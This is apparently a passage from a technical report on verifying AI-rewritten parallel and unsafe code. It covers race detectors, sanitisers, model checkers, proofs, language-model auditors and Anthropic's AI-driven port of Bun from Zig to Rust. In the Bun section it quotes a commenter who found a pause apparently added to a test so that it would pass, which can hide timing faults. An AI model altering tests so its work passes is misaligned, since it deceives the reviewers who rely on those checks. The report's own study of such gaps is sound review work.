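It misses aliasing faults for a similar reason. In the earlier function `write_both`, the reference `x` and the raw pointer `p` point to the same live variable. The fault depends on where each pointer came from, which neither the map nor the address records. ThreadSanitizer doesn't record it either. If two threads hold exclusive references to the whole of an array but write to separate halves, neither tool reports the fault. Finding it requires Miri or another aliasing checker.

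AddressSanitizer is still useful for rewrites that remove bounds checks. In ParEVO's matching program, it should report the out-of-range read if a test includes an edge endpoint just past the last vertex. If the endpoint is far outside the range, the read might land in another live array and go unnoticed. The spanning forest rewrite may read past the end of its edge vector, but AddressSanitizer can miss this if the vector has spare capacity, because the unused space is part of the same block of memory.

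IREE, a machine learning compiler project, estimates that AddressSanitizer doubles running time and triples memory use. Rust's compiler supports it with `-Zsanitizer=address`, and the Rust project now provides a ready-made target for it. AddressSanitizer and ThreadSanitizer can't share a build, so each needs its own build and test run.

Despite its name, UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer detects only some kinds of undefined behaviour. It adds checks to individual C and C++ operations, for example to detect signed integer overflow, shifts by an invalid amount and misaligned pointers. Each check examines only the values used in that operation, such as the two numbers in an addition. The checks therefore miss data races, which depend on what two threads did and how they synchronised, and aliasing faults, which depend on a pointer's history.

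Rust's listed sanitiser options do not include UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer. Its debug builds have some comparable checks, including one that stops the program if `get_unchecked` receives an index outside a slice, so an ordinary test can catch a bad index if it supplies one. This check does not cover the raw pointers that replace indexing in ParEVO's matching and minimum spanning forest rewrites.

### OpenMP programs and Archer

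OpenMP programs need extra support because most of their synchronisation takes place inside the OpenMP runtime library. Threads normally wait for one another at a barrier at the end of each parallel loop, so one thread can safely read an array element that another wrote in the previous loop. If the runtime was compiled without checks, ThreadSanitizer may fail to detect the barrier and report a false race.

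Archer is an open-source tool, now part of LLVM, that passes the runtime's synchronisation events to ThreadSanitizer. With A's clock at [1, 0] and B's at [0, 1], the barrier raises B's counter for A to 1. B's read in the second loop is then correctly ordered after A's write in the first. LLVM's OpenMP runtime can load Archer automatically when the program uses ThreadSanitizer:

```sh
clang++ -fopenmp -fsanitize=thread -O1 -g rewrite.cpp -o rewrite
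TSAN_OPTIONS=ignore_noninstrumented_modules=1 ./rewrite
```

The setting in the second command reduces false reports from libraries without the checks. ThreadSanitizer is also available in Intel's compilers for C, C++ and Fortran, according to HPC Wiki's *ThreadSanitizer*.

Researchers compare race detectors on DataRaceBench, a collection of small OpenMP programs, some with a known race and some without. They measure how many races a detector misses and how often it raises a false alarm. A high score is a reason to trust the detector, but it doesn't show that the tests run on an AI-rewritten program are good enough. The benchmark programs are short and usually execute their faulty lines, while a large application may reach its own only on particular inputs.

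Some of the benchmark's races occur within a single thread. OpenMP's `simd` annotation tells the compiler that it may process several loop iterations together with vector instructions:

```cpp
#pragma omp simd
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    a[i] = a[i - 1] + 1;
```

If each iteration of a loop needs the result of the previous one, a `simd` annotation can lead to wrong answers because it lets the compiler process several iterations together. ThreadSanitizer misses this error because all the accesses come from one thread, and it always treats a single thread's steps as ordered. Archer has the same limitation. A reviewer should therefore check `simd` annotations by hand and compare the program's output with that of a version without them.

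### GPU kernels

GPU programs have their own tools. NVIDIA supplies four with CUDA, its system for programming graphics processors. NVIDIA's *Compute Sanitizer* describes them:

- **memcheck** reports out-of-bounds and misaligned accesses.
- **racecheck** reports conflicting accesses that can cause data races in shared memory.
- **initcheck** reports reads of uninitialised global memory.
- **synccheck** reports invalid uses of synchronisation operations.

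NVIDIA states that racecheck examines only on-chip shared memory. On a GPU, "shared memory" means something narrower than it does elsewhere. A kernel's threads run in groups called blocks, and shared memory is the small, fast area of memory that each block has and that normally only its own threads use. All blocks can also use the much larger global memory, where a kernel usually reads its input and writes its results.

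The following kernel adds up an array and uses both kinds of memory. It assumes 256 threads per block and an array length that is a multiple of 256.

```cpp
__global__ void sum(const float *in, float *total) {
    __shared__ float part[256];
    int t = threadIdx.x;
    part[t] = in[blockIdx.x * 256 + t];
    __syncthreads();

    for (int s = 128; s > 0; s /= 2) {
        if (t < s) part[t] += part[t + s];
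        __syncthreads();
    }

    if (t == 0) *total += part[0];
}
```

Each thread copies one number into the array `part`, and the threads then add pairs until the block's total is in `part[0]`. The calls to `__syncthreads()` make every thread in the block wait for the others. An AI optimiser might delete the call inside the loop to save time, and a thread could then read a partial sum before another thread had finished writing it. Racecheck can report this race because `part` is in shared memory.

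The last line has a data race that racecheck does not cover. The first thread of each block adds its result to `total`, which is in global memory, so two blocks can read the same old value and lose an update. The repair is to use an atomic addition:

```cpp
if (t == 0) atomicAdd(total, part[0]);
```

A numerical test may tolerate the original fault, since losing one of 40,000 equal contributions changes the total by only 0.0025%.

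A clean racecheck run is useful only for the shared-memory part of a kernel. This is a serious limitation, because many GPU programs use global memory from several threads at once to avoid copying data. Researchers have built detectors that cover global memory, but most of them no longer work. iGUARD, one of the few usable ones, runs only on NVIDIA hardware, does not support the newer architectures, and appears to have no active maintainers. For a kernel written by an AI optimiser, a reviewer should therefore list every write to global memory and check whether two threads could reach the same address. If they could, the writes need atomic operations or some other synchronisation.

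The published results of GPU optimisers don't show how many of their kernels are free of races. Kernel-Smith, for example, reports a success rate but no race check. A race that causes no errors on the GPU used for testing may also cause them on a later GPU.

| Tool | Defects it reports | Main things it misses | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThreadSanitizer | Data races between threads in C, C++ and Rust | Code that did not run; races hidden by the order of events in that run; aliasing faults; outdated atomic values | 5 to 15 times the running time, 5 to 10 times the memory |
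| Archer with ThreadSanitizer | Data races between OpenMP threads | The same, including `simd` errors within one thread | ThreadSanitizer's cost, plus tracking of OpenMP events |
| AddressSanitizer | Accesses outside a block of memory or after the program has freed it | Data races; aliasing faults; wrong addresses that happen to be valid | About 2 times the running time, 3 times the memory |
| UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer | Certain invalid operations in C and C++, such as signed overflow | Data races; aliasing faults; all Rust code | Depends on which checks are on |
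| NVIDIA racecheck | Data races in a GPU's on-chip shared memory | Data races in global memory; code that did not run | Depends on the kernel |

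## Exploring schedules, proving race freedom and using AI reviewers

A race detector checks only the runs it observes, so a clean report leaves other schedules unchecked. A model checker runs a small test under every schedule that could change the result. A proof can also cover every input and every caller. Both methods take work, so programmers increasingly ask language models to look for races and unsound code. How far to trust a model's answer depends on the evidence provided with it.

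### Counting schedules

Consider the shared counter again, with two threads that each read, compute and write. A schedule gives three of the six positions to thread A and the rest to thread B, so there are 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 schedules. They fall into four groups:

| What happens | Number of schedules | Final counter |
|---|---|---|
| A writes before B reads | 1 | 2 |
| B writes before A reads | 1 | 2 |
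| Both read 0, and A writes first | 9 | 1 |
| Both read 0, and B writes first | 9 | 1 |

The program loses an update in 18 of the 20 schedules. An ordinary test may still pass nearly every time, because one thread often finishes before the other starts.

The nine schedules in a group differ only in the order of steps that cannot affect each other. It makes no difference which thread reads the 0 first, or when a thread does its private computation. If the reads and writes are atomic, a model checker can therefore run just one schedule from each group, which means four runs instead of 20. Researchers call this partial-order reduction. With ordinary reads and writes, the checker would stop at the first data race.

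The saving grows with the size of the program. Two threads of 10 steps each have 184,756 possible schedules, and two threads of 20 steps each have about 138 billion. If the threads never touch the same memory, all these schedules are equivalent, so one run is enough. Far fewer are equivalent when most steps are atomic operations on one shared queue, and the search may never finish.

GenMC, a model checker for C and C++, records each run as a graph that shows which write supplied the value of each read. It then explores runs in which a read takes its value from a different write. According to Pearce and colleagues, it runs exactly one execution from each group of equivalent ones. GenMC also lets a read take an outdated value if the memory ordering allows it, so it can find visibility bugs that no simple interleaving of steps produces.

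The tool's manual, MPI-SWS's *Usage*, demonstrates this on a message-passing program in which both the data and the flag are atomic. With a release store and an acquire load, there are only two executions. Thread B either finds the flag unset and does nothing, or finds it set and reads 42. If the store is `Relaxed` instead, GenMC reports within 0.02 seconds that B can read 0. Miri, which makes random choices, exposed a similar fault in about 25% of executions.

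### Loom, Shuttle and RustMC

Loom applies partial-order reduction to Rust tests. The programmer replaces the standard library's threads, locks and atomic types with Loom's versions, and Loom runs the test repeatedly under different schedules. Shuttle, developed at Amazon Web Services, needs similar replacements, but it samples schedules with the random scheduler of Burckhardt and colleagues instead of trying to cover them all. This lets it handle larger tests, but it may miss a schedule that makes the test fail.

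Both tools are seriously limited on code full of raw pointers, because they switch threads only at operations on their own types. If two threads each run `*p += 1` through a raw pointer under Shuttle, no switch can occur between the read and the write, so the counter always ends at 2 and the test passes despite the data race. Loom can check ordinary memory, but only where the program wraps it in Loom's version of `UnsafeCell`. The reviewer would have to edit the accesses under review, and Loom would not check any the reviewer missed.

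RustMC, built by Pearce and colleagues, doesn't need these edits. It extends GenMC and works on LLVM's intermediate code, which compilers can produce from both Rust and C. Miri would normally stop at the C call in the earlier example, where Rust threads call a C function to increment a global counter. RustMC links the Rust and C code into one program and reports that one thread can read the counter while another writes it. It also finds a race in which the main thread writes to an integer through a raw pointer while a second thread writes to it through a reference.

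Other bugs can be detected only if the test includes an assertion. Pearce and colleagues adapt one from the `rand` library, in which a function checks with the operating system whether a source of random numbers is available. It stores the result in one atomic variable and then sets another as a flag that the check is done, both with `Relaxed` ordering. A second thread can read the updated flag but the old result, and so wrongly treat the source as missing. The code is safe Rust and has no data race. RustMC finds the bug because the test asserts that both threads get the same result.

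RustMC supports only the threading parts of the standard library, so it probably can't run a program that uses Rayon. It may also fail when a program writes memory in units of one size and reads it in another. GenMC's manual now describes direct support for Rust, using a replacement standard library that leaves the program's own calls unchanged. The test must always end, and scheduling and memory ordering must be its only sources of random behaviour. GenMC handles simple waiting loops automatically. For other loops, the user can set a maximum number of repetitions, and the result then holds only up to that limit.

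Rust's *(WIP) Documentation for Miri-GenMC* describes an experimental combination of Miri and GenMC, which the option `-Zmiri-genmc` turns on. Users must switch off the aliasing check, so the code also needs an ordinary Miri run to check aliasing. The running time can grow faster than exponentially with the number of threads and how much they interact. Before the full search begins, another option can estimate how long it will take.

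| Tool | What it explores | Changes to the code | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loom | All schedules of a small test, apart from equivalent ones | Loom's threads, locks, atomics and `UnsafeCell` | Misses races on memory outside its own types; the number of schedules grows quickly |
| Shuttle | A random sample of schedules | Shuttle's threads, locks and atomics | Misses data races on ordinary memory and visibility bugs; may miss rare schedules |
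| RustMC | All executions of a small test, apart from equivalent ones | None to the memory accesses, but needs a modified Rust toolchain | Supports little of the standard library; needs bounded loops |
| Miri with GenMC | Nearly all executions that Rust's memory model allows | Hand-written limits on loops | Unfinished; cannot check aliasing at the same time |

None of these tools could exhaustively check one of ParEVO's graph programs on a large input. A reviewer would have to extract the function that shares memory and test it with two threads and a few elements. This test is still worth running because nearly all the bugs that Lu and colleagues studied needed no more than two threads to appear.

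### What a proof adds

Even a complete search covers only the test that the tool ran. If two threads can update six elements safely, it doesn't follow that 32 threads can safely update a million. A proof can cover every array length and number of threads. For a function that gives each thread its own range of an array, the proof would show that the ranges always stay inside the array and never overlap, so no schedule could make two threads write to the same element.

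Proofs about shared memory often use permissions. *A Formal Semantics of C with OpenMP Parallelism* (Du, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses them to define what an OpenMP program may do. A thread can write to a location only if it has write permission, and while it has that permission, no other thread may read or write the location. Threads can exchange permissions at a barrier.

If two threads add to an unprotected counter between the same two barriers, only one can hold the permission. The other has no next step under the rules, so the execution gets stuck. Du and colleagues prove that synchronisation orders any two conflicting accesses in an execution, so any successful execution is free of data races.

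The theorem applies to one execution at a time. To show that a whole program is safe, someone must still prove that no input or schedule makes the program get stuck. The rules also aren't executable yet, so a reviewer can't run a rewrite against them. They cover the most common OpenMP constructs, but not the weaker atomic operations or the `nowait` option, which removes the barrier at the end of a loop.

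A program can be free of races and still compute the wrong answer. Du and colleagues discuss a loop that adds 3 to `k` and then adds `k` to `s`, 128 times. It leaves `s` at 24,768 when run sequentially. An OpenMP annotation can give each thread private copies of both variables, starting at 0, and add the copies together at the end. With two threads doing 64 iterations each, `k` correctly ends at 384, but `s` is only 12,480, because the second thread starts its copy of `k` at 0 instead of 192.

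Proofs also exist for unsafe Rust code. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes a proof covering 19 functions of the standard library's linked list, which handles raw pointers throughout. The proof shows that no well-typed caller can make those functions cause undefined behaviour. A reviewer wants the same property for a rewrite, although a linked list does not itself share memory between threads.

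Verifiers can handle concurrent unsafe code, but experts have to do much of the work. RustBelt, a machine-checked model of Rust's core, includes soundness proofs for versions of the standard library's mutex and its shared-ownership type `Arc`. Tools such as Verus and VeriFast can check proofs about threads that share memory if a programmer writes down which thread holds which permission at each point. Kani needs fewer such annotations but checks only sequential code. Most unsafe code has no such proof. According to *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, the soundness of unsafe code rests on the developer's reasoning, which is typically recorded only in comments.

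### Predicting races from source code

Asking a language model to check code for races is much easier than writing a proof that there are none. ParEVO does not use a language model for this, partly because a 2024 study by Singh and others found models unreliable on low-level parallel code. Researchers have more recently tried to train models for the task.

In *Learning Reasoning World Models for Parallel Code*, Singh, Guha and colleagues (2026) had language models write parallel programming problems and several OpenMP solutions to each. They ran the solutions under ThreadSanitizer and had another model explain how each program produced the observed result. They then fine-tuned small models on about 27,000 of these examples and tested those models on DataRaceBench.

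| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 64.3% | 72.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters | 67.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion parameters | 66.4% | 75.2% |

Even the best model was wrong about one program in four. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates contain a race, and a model is right 75% of the time on both racy and race-free code. It would flag about 275 candidates, but only about 38 of those would contain a race, and it would miss the other 12 racy candidates. The training data may also label some racy programs as race-free, because ThreadSanitizer reports nothing if a race doesn't occur in the run.

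The predictions were more useful as advice. When Singh and colleagues gave them to other models trying to fix races, the 14-billion-parameter model's feedback raised the success rate by between 6.1% and 11.1% over the models' own feedback. These are small models, so the results don't show how well a leading model of late 2026 would do.

### Agents that audit Rust libraries

Agents built on stronger models raise very few false alarms. In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, Momeu and Sen (2026) asked agents to audit `git2`, a Rust library that wraps C code. The agents could read both languages, write programs, and run them under Miri and the sanitisers. Over 24 audits, agents built on Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported 838 findings, and a judge rated only one false.

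Another language model, Claude Fable 5.2, judged the findings, and no person graded them. Momeu and Sen did get some independent evidence from a random sample of 50 findings. Of these, 33 came with a program that could run, and 31 of those programs reproduced the stored result in full. The 838 findings include many repeats, and some restate bugs the agents had read about on the project's public issue tracker.

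They then audited 16 widely used libraries and confirmed 225 cases of undefined behaviour, 23 of which involved threads. They have reported 83 of their findings so far. Maintainers have fixed 26 and rejected none. BorrowSanitizer, though still under development, confirmed 13 aliasing violations in programs that Miri couldn't run because they execute C code.

One of the thread bugs closely resembles the `Counter` type at the start of the report. `git2` declared that a program could safely move a `Diff`, which describes the changes between two versions of a project, to another thread. But a `Diff` keeps a pointer to the project's repository, which the first thread may still be using. ThreadSanitizer reported a data race in all 10 runs of a short test written in safe Rust. Without ThreadSanitizer, the test finished normally. The maintainers fixed the bug by removing the declaration.

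*Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes several memory-safety bugs that Microsoft's FORGE Lab also found with an AI scanner. The verification contest that produced the linked-list proof had found no new memory-safety bugs. The Rust Foundation took this as an endorsement of the library's existing tests, but Bae's results weaken that inference.

The low false-alarm rate doesn't measure how many defects the agents missed. Momeu and Sen couldn't calculate the share that the agents found, because nobody has a complete list of the defects in `git2`. They counted 51 distinct defects that were not already public, and 15 of these turned up in only one of the 24 audits. A single audit can therefore miss many defects, and there are probably others that no audit found. The agents also tended to look only for the kinds of defect they expected. Unless prompted to check the documentation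 of unsafe functions, they found no new cases in which it left out a condition that callers must meet.

### Mizzle: machine-checked proofs that a race exists

*Mizzle* (Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti, 2026) requires a model to prove each bug it reports. Mizzle is a logic for concurrent programs in OCaml, a functional programming language. A proof describes one execution that reaches the bug, and the proof assistant Rocq checks every step. To prove a data race, the model must show that the execution reaches a point where the next steps of two threads access the same location, at least one of them writes, and at least one is not atomic.

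Suppose iterations 0 and 1 of a parallel loop both write to the same array element. The proof starts both iterations, advances each to just before its write, and stops. The proof only has to show that the language allows this state, however rarely it occurs in practice.

Moine and colleagues translated 34 racy programs from DataRaceBench into OCaml and gave them to Claude Opus 5.5. It proved the race in every program in each of three attempts, at an average cost of $0.43 and in about a minute. For comparison, they ran each program 100 times under ThreadSanitizer, which reported races in 31 of the 34. One of the programs it missed had the fault just described. By default, the parallel loop ran the two iterations one after the other on the same thread. A different setting for dividing up the work would have exposed the race.

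This result is stronger evidence about writing proofs than about finding bugs, because the model knew that every program was faulty and may have seen the well-known benchmark during training. In a more realistic test, an agent searched Saturn, an OCaml library of concurrent data structures, and found and proved two previously unknown bugs. One of them, which occasionally makes a structure report the wrong size, appeared in only about 1 in 20,000 runs of a script written to trigger it.

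A reviewer would have to translate a Rust or C++ rewrite into OCaml before applying Mizzle to it. The logic also assumes that threads take turns and always see the latest values, so it can't prove bugs that depend on weak memory ordering, such as those caused by a missing `Release`.

### What a checkable witness settles

A failing test and a machine-checked proof are both witnesses, meaning evidence that a reviewer can check without trusting whoever produced it. For ParEVO's matching rewrite, a witness could be a short test in safe Rust that builds a graph with three vertices and an edge to vertex 10. If Miri reports an out-of-bounds read inside `maximal_matching`, the function is unsound, even if the test came from a model that is usually wrong.

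The reviewer still has to check that the test is fair. The test should contain no unsafe code of its own, and adding the line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` makes the compiler enforce this. The report should also trace back to the rewrite, not to a library it uses. A proof needs a similar check, because a model could prove a weaker statement than the one it was given. Moine and colleagues confirmed by hand that the model had not changed any final statement or added assumptions.

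Asking for witnesses also reduces the number of unsupported findings. An AI audit of Rust libraries, published by Openwall (2026), discarded or downgraded every candidate without a working test. In Momeu and Sen's study, Claude Opus 5.5 stored a sanitiser or Miri report for 3 of its 99 findings without guidance, and for 48 of 100 when the prompt set rules for evidence. But the same guidance led it to omit more real defects. It wrongly left 28 of 91 suspected defects unfiled, compared with 13 of 124 without guidance. A reviewer should therefore also ask for a separate list of unconfirmed suspicions.

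If a model reports no bugs, the reviewer has no bad execution to check. One bad execution proves that a race exists, but ruling races out means covering every execution, which the model has not done. The reviewer can judge the result only by the model's reliability, which is hard to measure without a set of known bugs. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UnsafeChecker*, used such a set to test their static analyser, a tool that examines code without running it. It found 36 of the 53 bugs, and about half of its alerts were correct, but it doesn't look for data races.

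A reviewer could test an AI reviewer in the same way by planting faults in a sound version of the program, such as a weakened `Release` store, a repeated index, or a writable pointer taken from a shared reference. If the model finds only six of ten planted faults, its failure to report any in the real rewrite is weak evidence that the rewrite is sound. Finding all ten would be more reassuring, but real faults may be harder to spot than planted ones.

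## How often AI-written code fails these checks

Most published figures on AI-written parallel code come from ordinary tests, so they measure how often the code gives wrong answers, not how often it has undefined behaviour or data races. Suppose a model writes 100 parallel programs, 80 pass their tests, and 12 of those 80 contain a data race. A study that only ran tests would report a success rate of 80%. Someone deciding whether to accept a program that passes its tests needs to know how many passing programs contain a race, which here is 12 out of 80, or 15%. Finding that figure takes a race detector, an aliasing checker or a careful reading of the code.

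### Measured race rates for very small models

In December 2025, Devadiga reported data race rates for three language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Each model received a summary of the loops and memory accesses in a C or C++ program, then selected which loops to run in parallel and which variables each thread needed its own copy of. Another part of the system then wrote the parallel code. The test programs included matrix multiplication, PageRank and a Fourier transform. Devadiga also checked the output of conventional compilers for comparison.

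| Source of the parallel version | Passed verification | Free of races | Passed the sanitisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models told to compare several lines of reasoning | 88% | 91% | 85% |
| Models given a plain request | 78% | 82% | 75% |
| Polly, LLVM's loop optimiser | 95% | 97% | 93% |
| GCC compiler | 92% | 94% | 90% |

Between 9% and 18% of the models' programs had a reported race, depending on the prompt. Some of those reports were probably false. Polly parallelises a loop only if it can prove that the iterations are independent, yet races were reported in 3% of its programs. The rate for GCC is 6%, although at the optimisation level given in the paper, GCC creates no threads unless the user adds another option. An OpenMP runtime library compiled without race checks could explain such reports. If all the compilers' reports are false alarms, and the models' programs produce false alarms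 at the same rate, the real race rate would be roughly 3% to 6% with the better prompt and 12% to 15% with the plain one. Any missed races would make the real rates higher.

The paper's claim that sanitisers caught every incorrect change has no independent support. To test it, Devadiga would have needed a second way to find incorrect programs, such as a set of known races, but the paper describes none. A program with a race that the sanitisers missed would therefore have counted as correct. It is also unclear what "verification" means in the table, because more programs passed it than passed the sanitisers in every row. If both percentages refer to the same programs, at least 3 in 100 of the models' programs passed verification despite a sanitiser report.

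These are the only race rates for AI-written programs in the studies considered here, and they come from models far smaller than those used in ParEVO. Yang and colleagues confirmed no races in ParEVO's C++ training data, but that code did not come from a search for faster code.

### Task-based programs judged by their output

Two studies from 2026 used larger models but checked only the programs' results. Both concern task-based code, in which a program divides its work into tasks and a runtime library decides which thread runs each one. The programmer must state which tasks depend on others and have to wait for them. If one of these dependencies is missing, two tasks can use the same memory at once.

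In the February study, Bantel and colleagues gave single prompts to ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 and Qwen-Coder 3 and sorted the errors by how hard they were to fix. Missing or outdated header files were easy to fix, while the incorrectly shared arrays mentioned earlier were among the more severe errors. Some programs failed on 24, 48 and 96 cores, possibly because every program split its work into 128 tasks, which cannot be divided evenly among those numbers of cores.

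Qwen-Coder often wrote programs that estimate π from random points, with all the tasks drawing from a single global random number generator. Bantel and colleagues discuss this as a reason for poor scaling, but it may also point to hidden races. C++'s standard generators do not synchronise access to their own state, so without a lock these programs have a data race. Even if the race disturbed the sequence of random numbers, the estimate could still be close enough to 3.14 to pass the test. Bantel and colleagues conclude that models leave "latent race conditions" in complex programs, but they do not report using a race detector or give a rate for these races.

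In *Can Agentic LLMs Write Task-Based Parallel Code?*, Bantel, Roth and colleagues (2026) let models compile and test their own code. Five models with downloadable weights each wrote seven numerical programs in five versions, one serial and four parallel, for a total of 175 programs. The two weakest models rarely compiled anything and almost never succeeded. The other three did much better on the 28 parallel programs each had to write.

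| Model | Parallel programs with correct output | Of these, programs that actually ran in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion parameters | 23 of 28 | 23 |
| Ornith 1.5, 35 billion parameters | 22 of 28 | 22 |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | 23 of 28 | 16 |

Seven of Qwen3.6's supposedly parallel programs contained no parallelism. Some were plain serial loops, and others handed the whole serial algorithm to the runtime library as one task. They gave the right answers, and they can't have a race between tasks because they never run two at once. Including them in a study would lower the reported race rate without making the parallel code any safer. They would score poorly on speed in an optimiser's fitness function, because they do everything in order.

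Bantel and colleagues inspected every program that gave a wrong result or timed out. Of these 18 programs, seven had errors in the algorithm or in array positions, and two had missing or incorrect task dependencies. One of the two was a Cholesky factorisation, which processes a matrix in square tiles. Its mistake resembles the first of these two OpenMP annotations:

```cpp
double *tile = matrix + start;

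#pragma omp task depend(inout: tile)     // address of the pointer variable
#pragma omp task depend(inout: tile[0])  // address of the data
```

OpenMP orders tasks by the addresses they list. The model had listed local pointer variables, whose memory the program reused, instead of the tiles they pointed to. The tasks therefore lost their ordering, and any two that touched the same tile could race.

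The study caught this mistake because the output was wrong. Checking output gives much weaker evidence about the 61 programs that passed and did run in parallel. Bantel and colleagues ran each program twice at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 threads, so at most 12 runs, those with more than one thread, could have exposed a race. A program that fails in a fifth of such runs would still pass all 12 about 7% of the time. The thread counts are also all powers of two, so these tests could not have caught the kind of failure that the February study found on 24 and 48 cores.

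Testing at several thread counts did reveal a bug in another case. A program for estimating π converted its step count, 2³², to a 32-bit integer, which turned it into 0. The program then created a single task, which covered only the first thread's share of the work, so the answer was right only with one thread.

Letting the model run its code made a large difference to these pass rates. Of the 108 programs that a model compiled at least once, 90 passed the output check, compared with 5 of the 67 that it never compiled. An AI optimiser always compiles and tests its candidates, so visible errors should be rare in what it returns, but this process doesn't filter out races that leave the output correct.

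### The Bun port

The best-documented case of AI-written unsafe Rust comes from porting an existing program, not from a search for parallel speed. The program, Bun, runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its developers wrote it in Zig, a systems language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and had to keep fixing crashes and memory leaks. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that the language model Claude translated the 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner is not a neutral source, because he created Bun and works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and acquired Bun in December 2025.

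Claude had to preserve Bun's structure and behaviour file by file, and nobody selected versions by their running time, so the case is mainly evidence about large test suites and unsafe code. The process was careful in some respects. Before the translation, Claude went through every field of every data structure to work out how long the memory behind it stayed valid. During the translation, one copy of the model wrote each piece of code, and at least two others checked it for faults.

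These reviewers found real memory errors. In one case, new code that compiled and looked plausible called a C library to close a connection, then immediately released the connection's memory. The library closes connections a little after the call, so it would have used the released memory and then released it again.

On Debian Linux, the test suite contains 60,624 tests, which make about 1.39 million checks. The whole suite passed on six platforms before Sumner merged the port into Bun's main branch on 14 May 2026. He says nobody skipped or deleted a test. nlsmdn's *Slopcoding at 90k GitHub Stars* quotes a commenter who found a new pause in one test, apparently added to make it pass. A pause changes the schedule, so it can hide a timing fault without removing the test.

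### Undefined behaviour from safe code

On 15 May, a programmer called AwesomeQubic filed an issue stating that the code failed basic Miri checks and allowed undefined behaviour in safe Rust. *99.8% Test Coverage, 0.2% Undefined Behavior* (2026), a blog post about the case, gives a simplified version of the fault. The 99.8% in the title is the share of tests that passed at an earlier stage of the port, not test coverage.

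```rust
struct PathString {
    slice: &'static [u8],
}

impl PathString {
    fn init(s: &[u8]) -> PathString {
        PathString { slice: unsafe { std::mem::transmute(s) } }
    }
    fn slice(&self) -> &[u8] { self.slice }
}

let text = Box::new(*b"Hello World");
let path = PathString::init(&*text);
drop(text);
println!("{:?}", path.slice());
```

Every Rust reference has a lifetime, the part of the program during which it is valid. The compiler normally rejects code that uses a reference after the memory it points to has been freed. Here, `transmute` changes the reference's lifetime to `'static`, so the compiler treats it as valid until the program ends. The last four lines then store some text, make a `PathString` from it, free the text and read it again. None of those lines contains `unsafe`, but the program reads freed memory, and Miri reports a dangling reference.

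Zig's compiler doesn't track pointer lifetimes, so the programmer has to keep the text alive. The port also left this to the programmer but made `init` a safe function, which in Rust means no caller should be able to misuse it. Bun's developers fixed this by marking `init` as unsafe and documenting that the text must outlive the `PathString`. According to the blog post, giving the type a proper lifetime would have meant changing about 70 calls to the function. The compiler still doesn't check that the text lives long enough, but programmers who call `init` now have to acknowledge the condition.

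According to the blog post, Miri caught the bug on the first day. But it did so only because someone had already suspected the function and written a program that misused it. Miri checks only the executions it is given, so a test that kept the text alive would have passed. The issue therefore proves that the function was unsound, but not that Bun ever read freed memory when people used it.

Bun's own tests could not have filled the gap. They are TypeScript programs that run in the finished Bun, which includes a large JavaScript engine written in C++, and Miri cannot interpret that engine. The developers had to write separate Rust tests for the parts that Miri can run.

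Running Miri on the existing unit tests before the merge would have found at least one fault. On 17 May an outside contributor, Dicklesworthstone (2026), proposed in *fix* to delete a linked list whose unit test broke the Stacked Borrows rules under Miri. Nothing in Bun used the list, so the fault did no harm. nlsmdn also mentions a second issue, filed the same day as the first, about a different kind of undefined behaviour.

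### The audit of 13,365 unsafe blocks

Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), an AI-generated report dated 21 May, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks. It estimated that about 9,300 could become safe code and about 4,000 would have to stay unsafe, many of them because they call C or C++ libraries. Two classifiers sorted the largest groups independently, and a further step settled their disagreements by rechecking the code.

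The two most common patterns together account for 2,750 blocks, about a fifth of the total. One uses raw pointers to objects that track an operation in progress. In the other, a method receives a shared reference to an object (`&self`), casts it to an exclusive one (`&mut`), and changes the object through it. This is normal with Zig pointers, but in Rust it can break the aliasing rules, as the same kind of cast does in ParEVO's minimum spanning forest rewrite.

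The 13,365 blocks are places to check for defects, and most of them may be sound. The count is a poor measure of how many safe functions can cause undefined behaviour, and a repair can even raise it. On 21 May, Sumner proposed a fix in *picohttp* for another use of freed memory that safe code could trigger. A `Header`, which holds one line of information from a web request, stored addresses pointing into a buffer. It had no lifetime tying it to that buffer, so a program could free the buffer and keep the header. The fix added the lifetime, and the faulty program no longer compiles.

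In the files that Sumner listed, the fix raised the number of unsafe items from 406 to 436, even though it left fewer ways to cause undefined behaviour from safe code. Code that had silently extended a header's lifetime now had to do so in an unsafe block, with a comment giving the reason. nlsmdn's comparison with Deno, a similar program with about half as many unsafe blocks per line, is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. As the audit points out, Deno also keeps more of its C++ connections in a separate library.

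An automated reviewer found a related weakness in the same proposal. A safe function, `build_request`, returns a request declared valid forever, although another object owns its contents. Sumner replied that the function already worked this way and that changing it was a separate task. So known unsoundness can remain in a program for a while even when its developers are working to remove it.

The `Header` fix came with five new Rust tests, and Sumner added the library to the list that Miri checks automatically. The tests passed, but they didn't cover the C functions that parse real web traffic. Miri also ran with Tree Borrows, which accepts some code that Stacked Borrows rejects, so the check might miss a fault like the one in the linked list.

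By July, the developers were running Miri on what Sumner called a growing part of the code. They had also completed 11 rounds of AI security review and had run Bun's parsers on 100 billion generated inputs, which led to about 15 fixes. The code still contained about 13,000 uses of `unsafe`, and 78% of the `unsafe` blocks were a single line.

Sumner lists 19 regressions from the port, all since fixed. In one, the port had copied an old Zig error that let the program write one element past the end of an array. On macOS and Linux, the Zig version ran without bounds checks and could have overwritten other memory. In the Rust version, a bounds check stopped the program with an error message, and the developers found the bug.

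Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, switched to Bun's Rust port on 17 June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed. Bun's first numbered release in Rust followed on 20 August (jarred, ciro and colleagues, *Bun 1.4*, 2026). Smooth operation is good evidence that the port works for its users but weak evidence that it is sound, because `PathString` also caused no visible trouble as long as every caller kept the text in memory.

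### Rates that remain unmeasured

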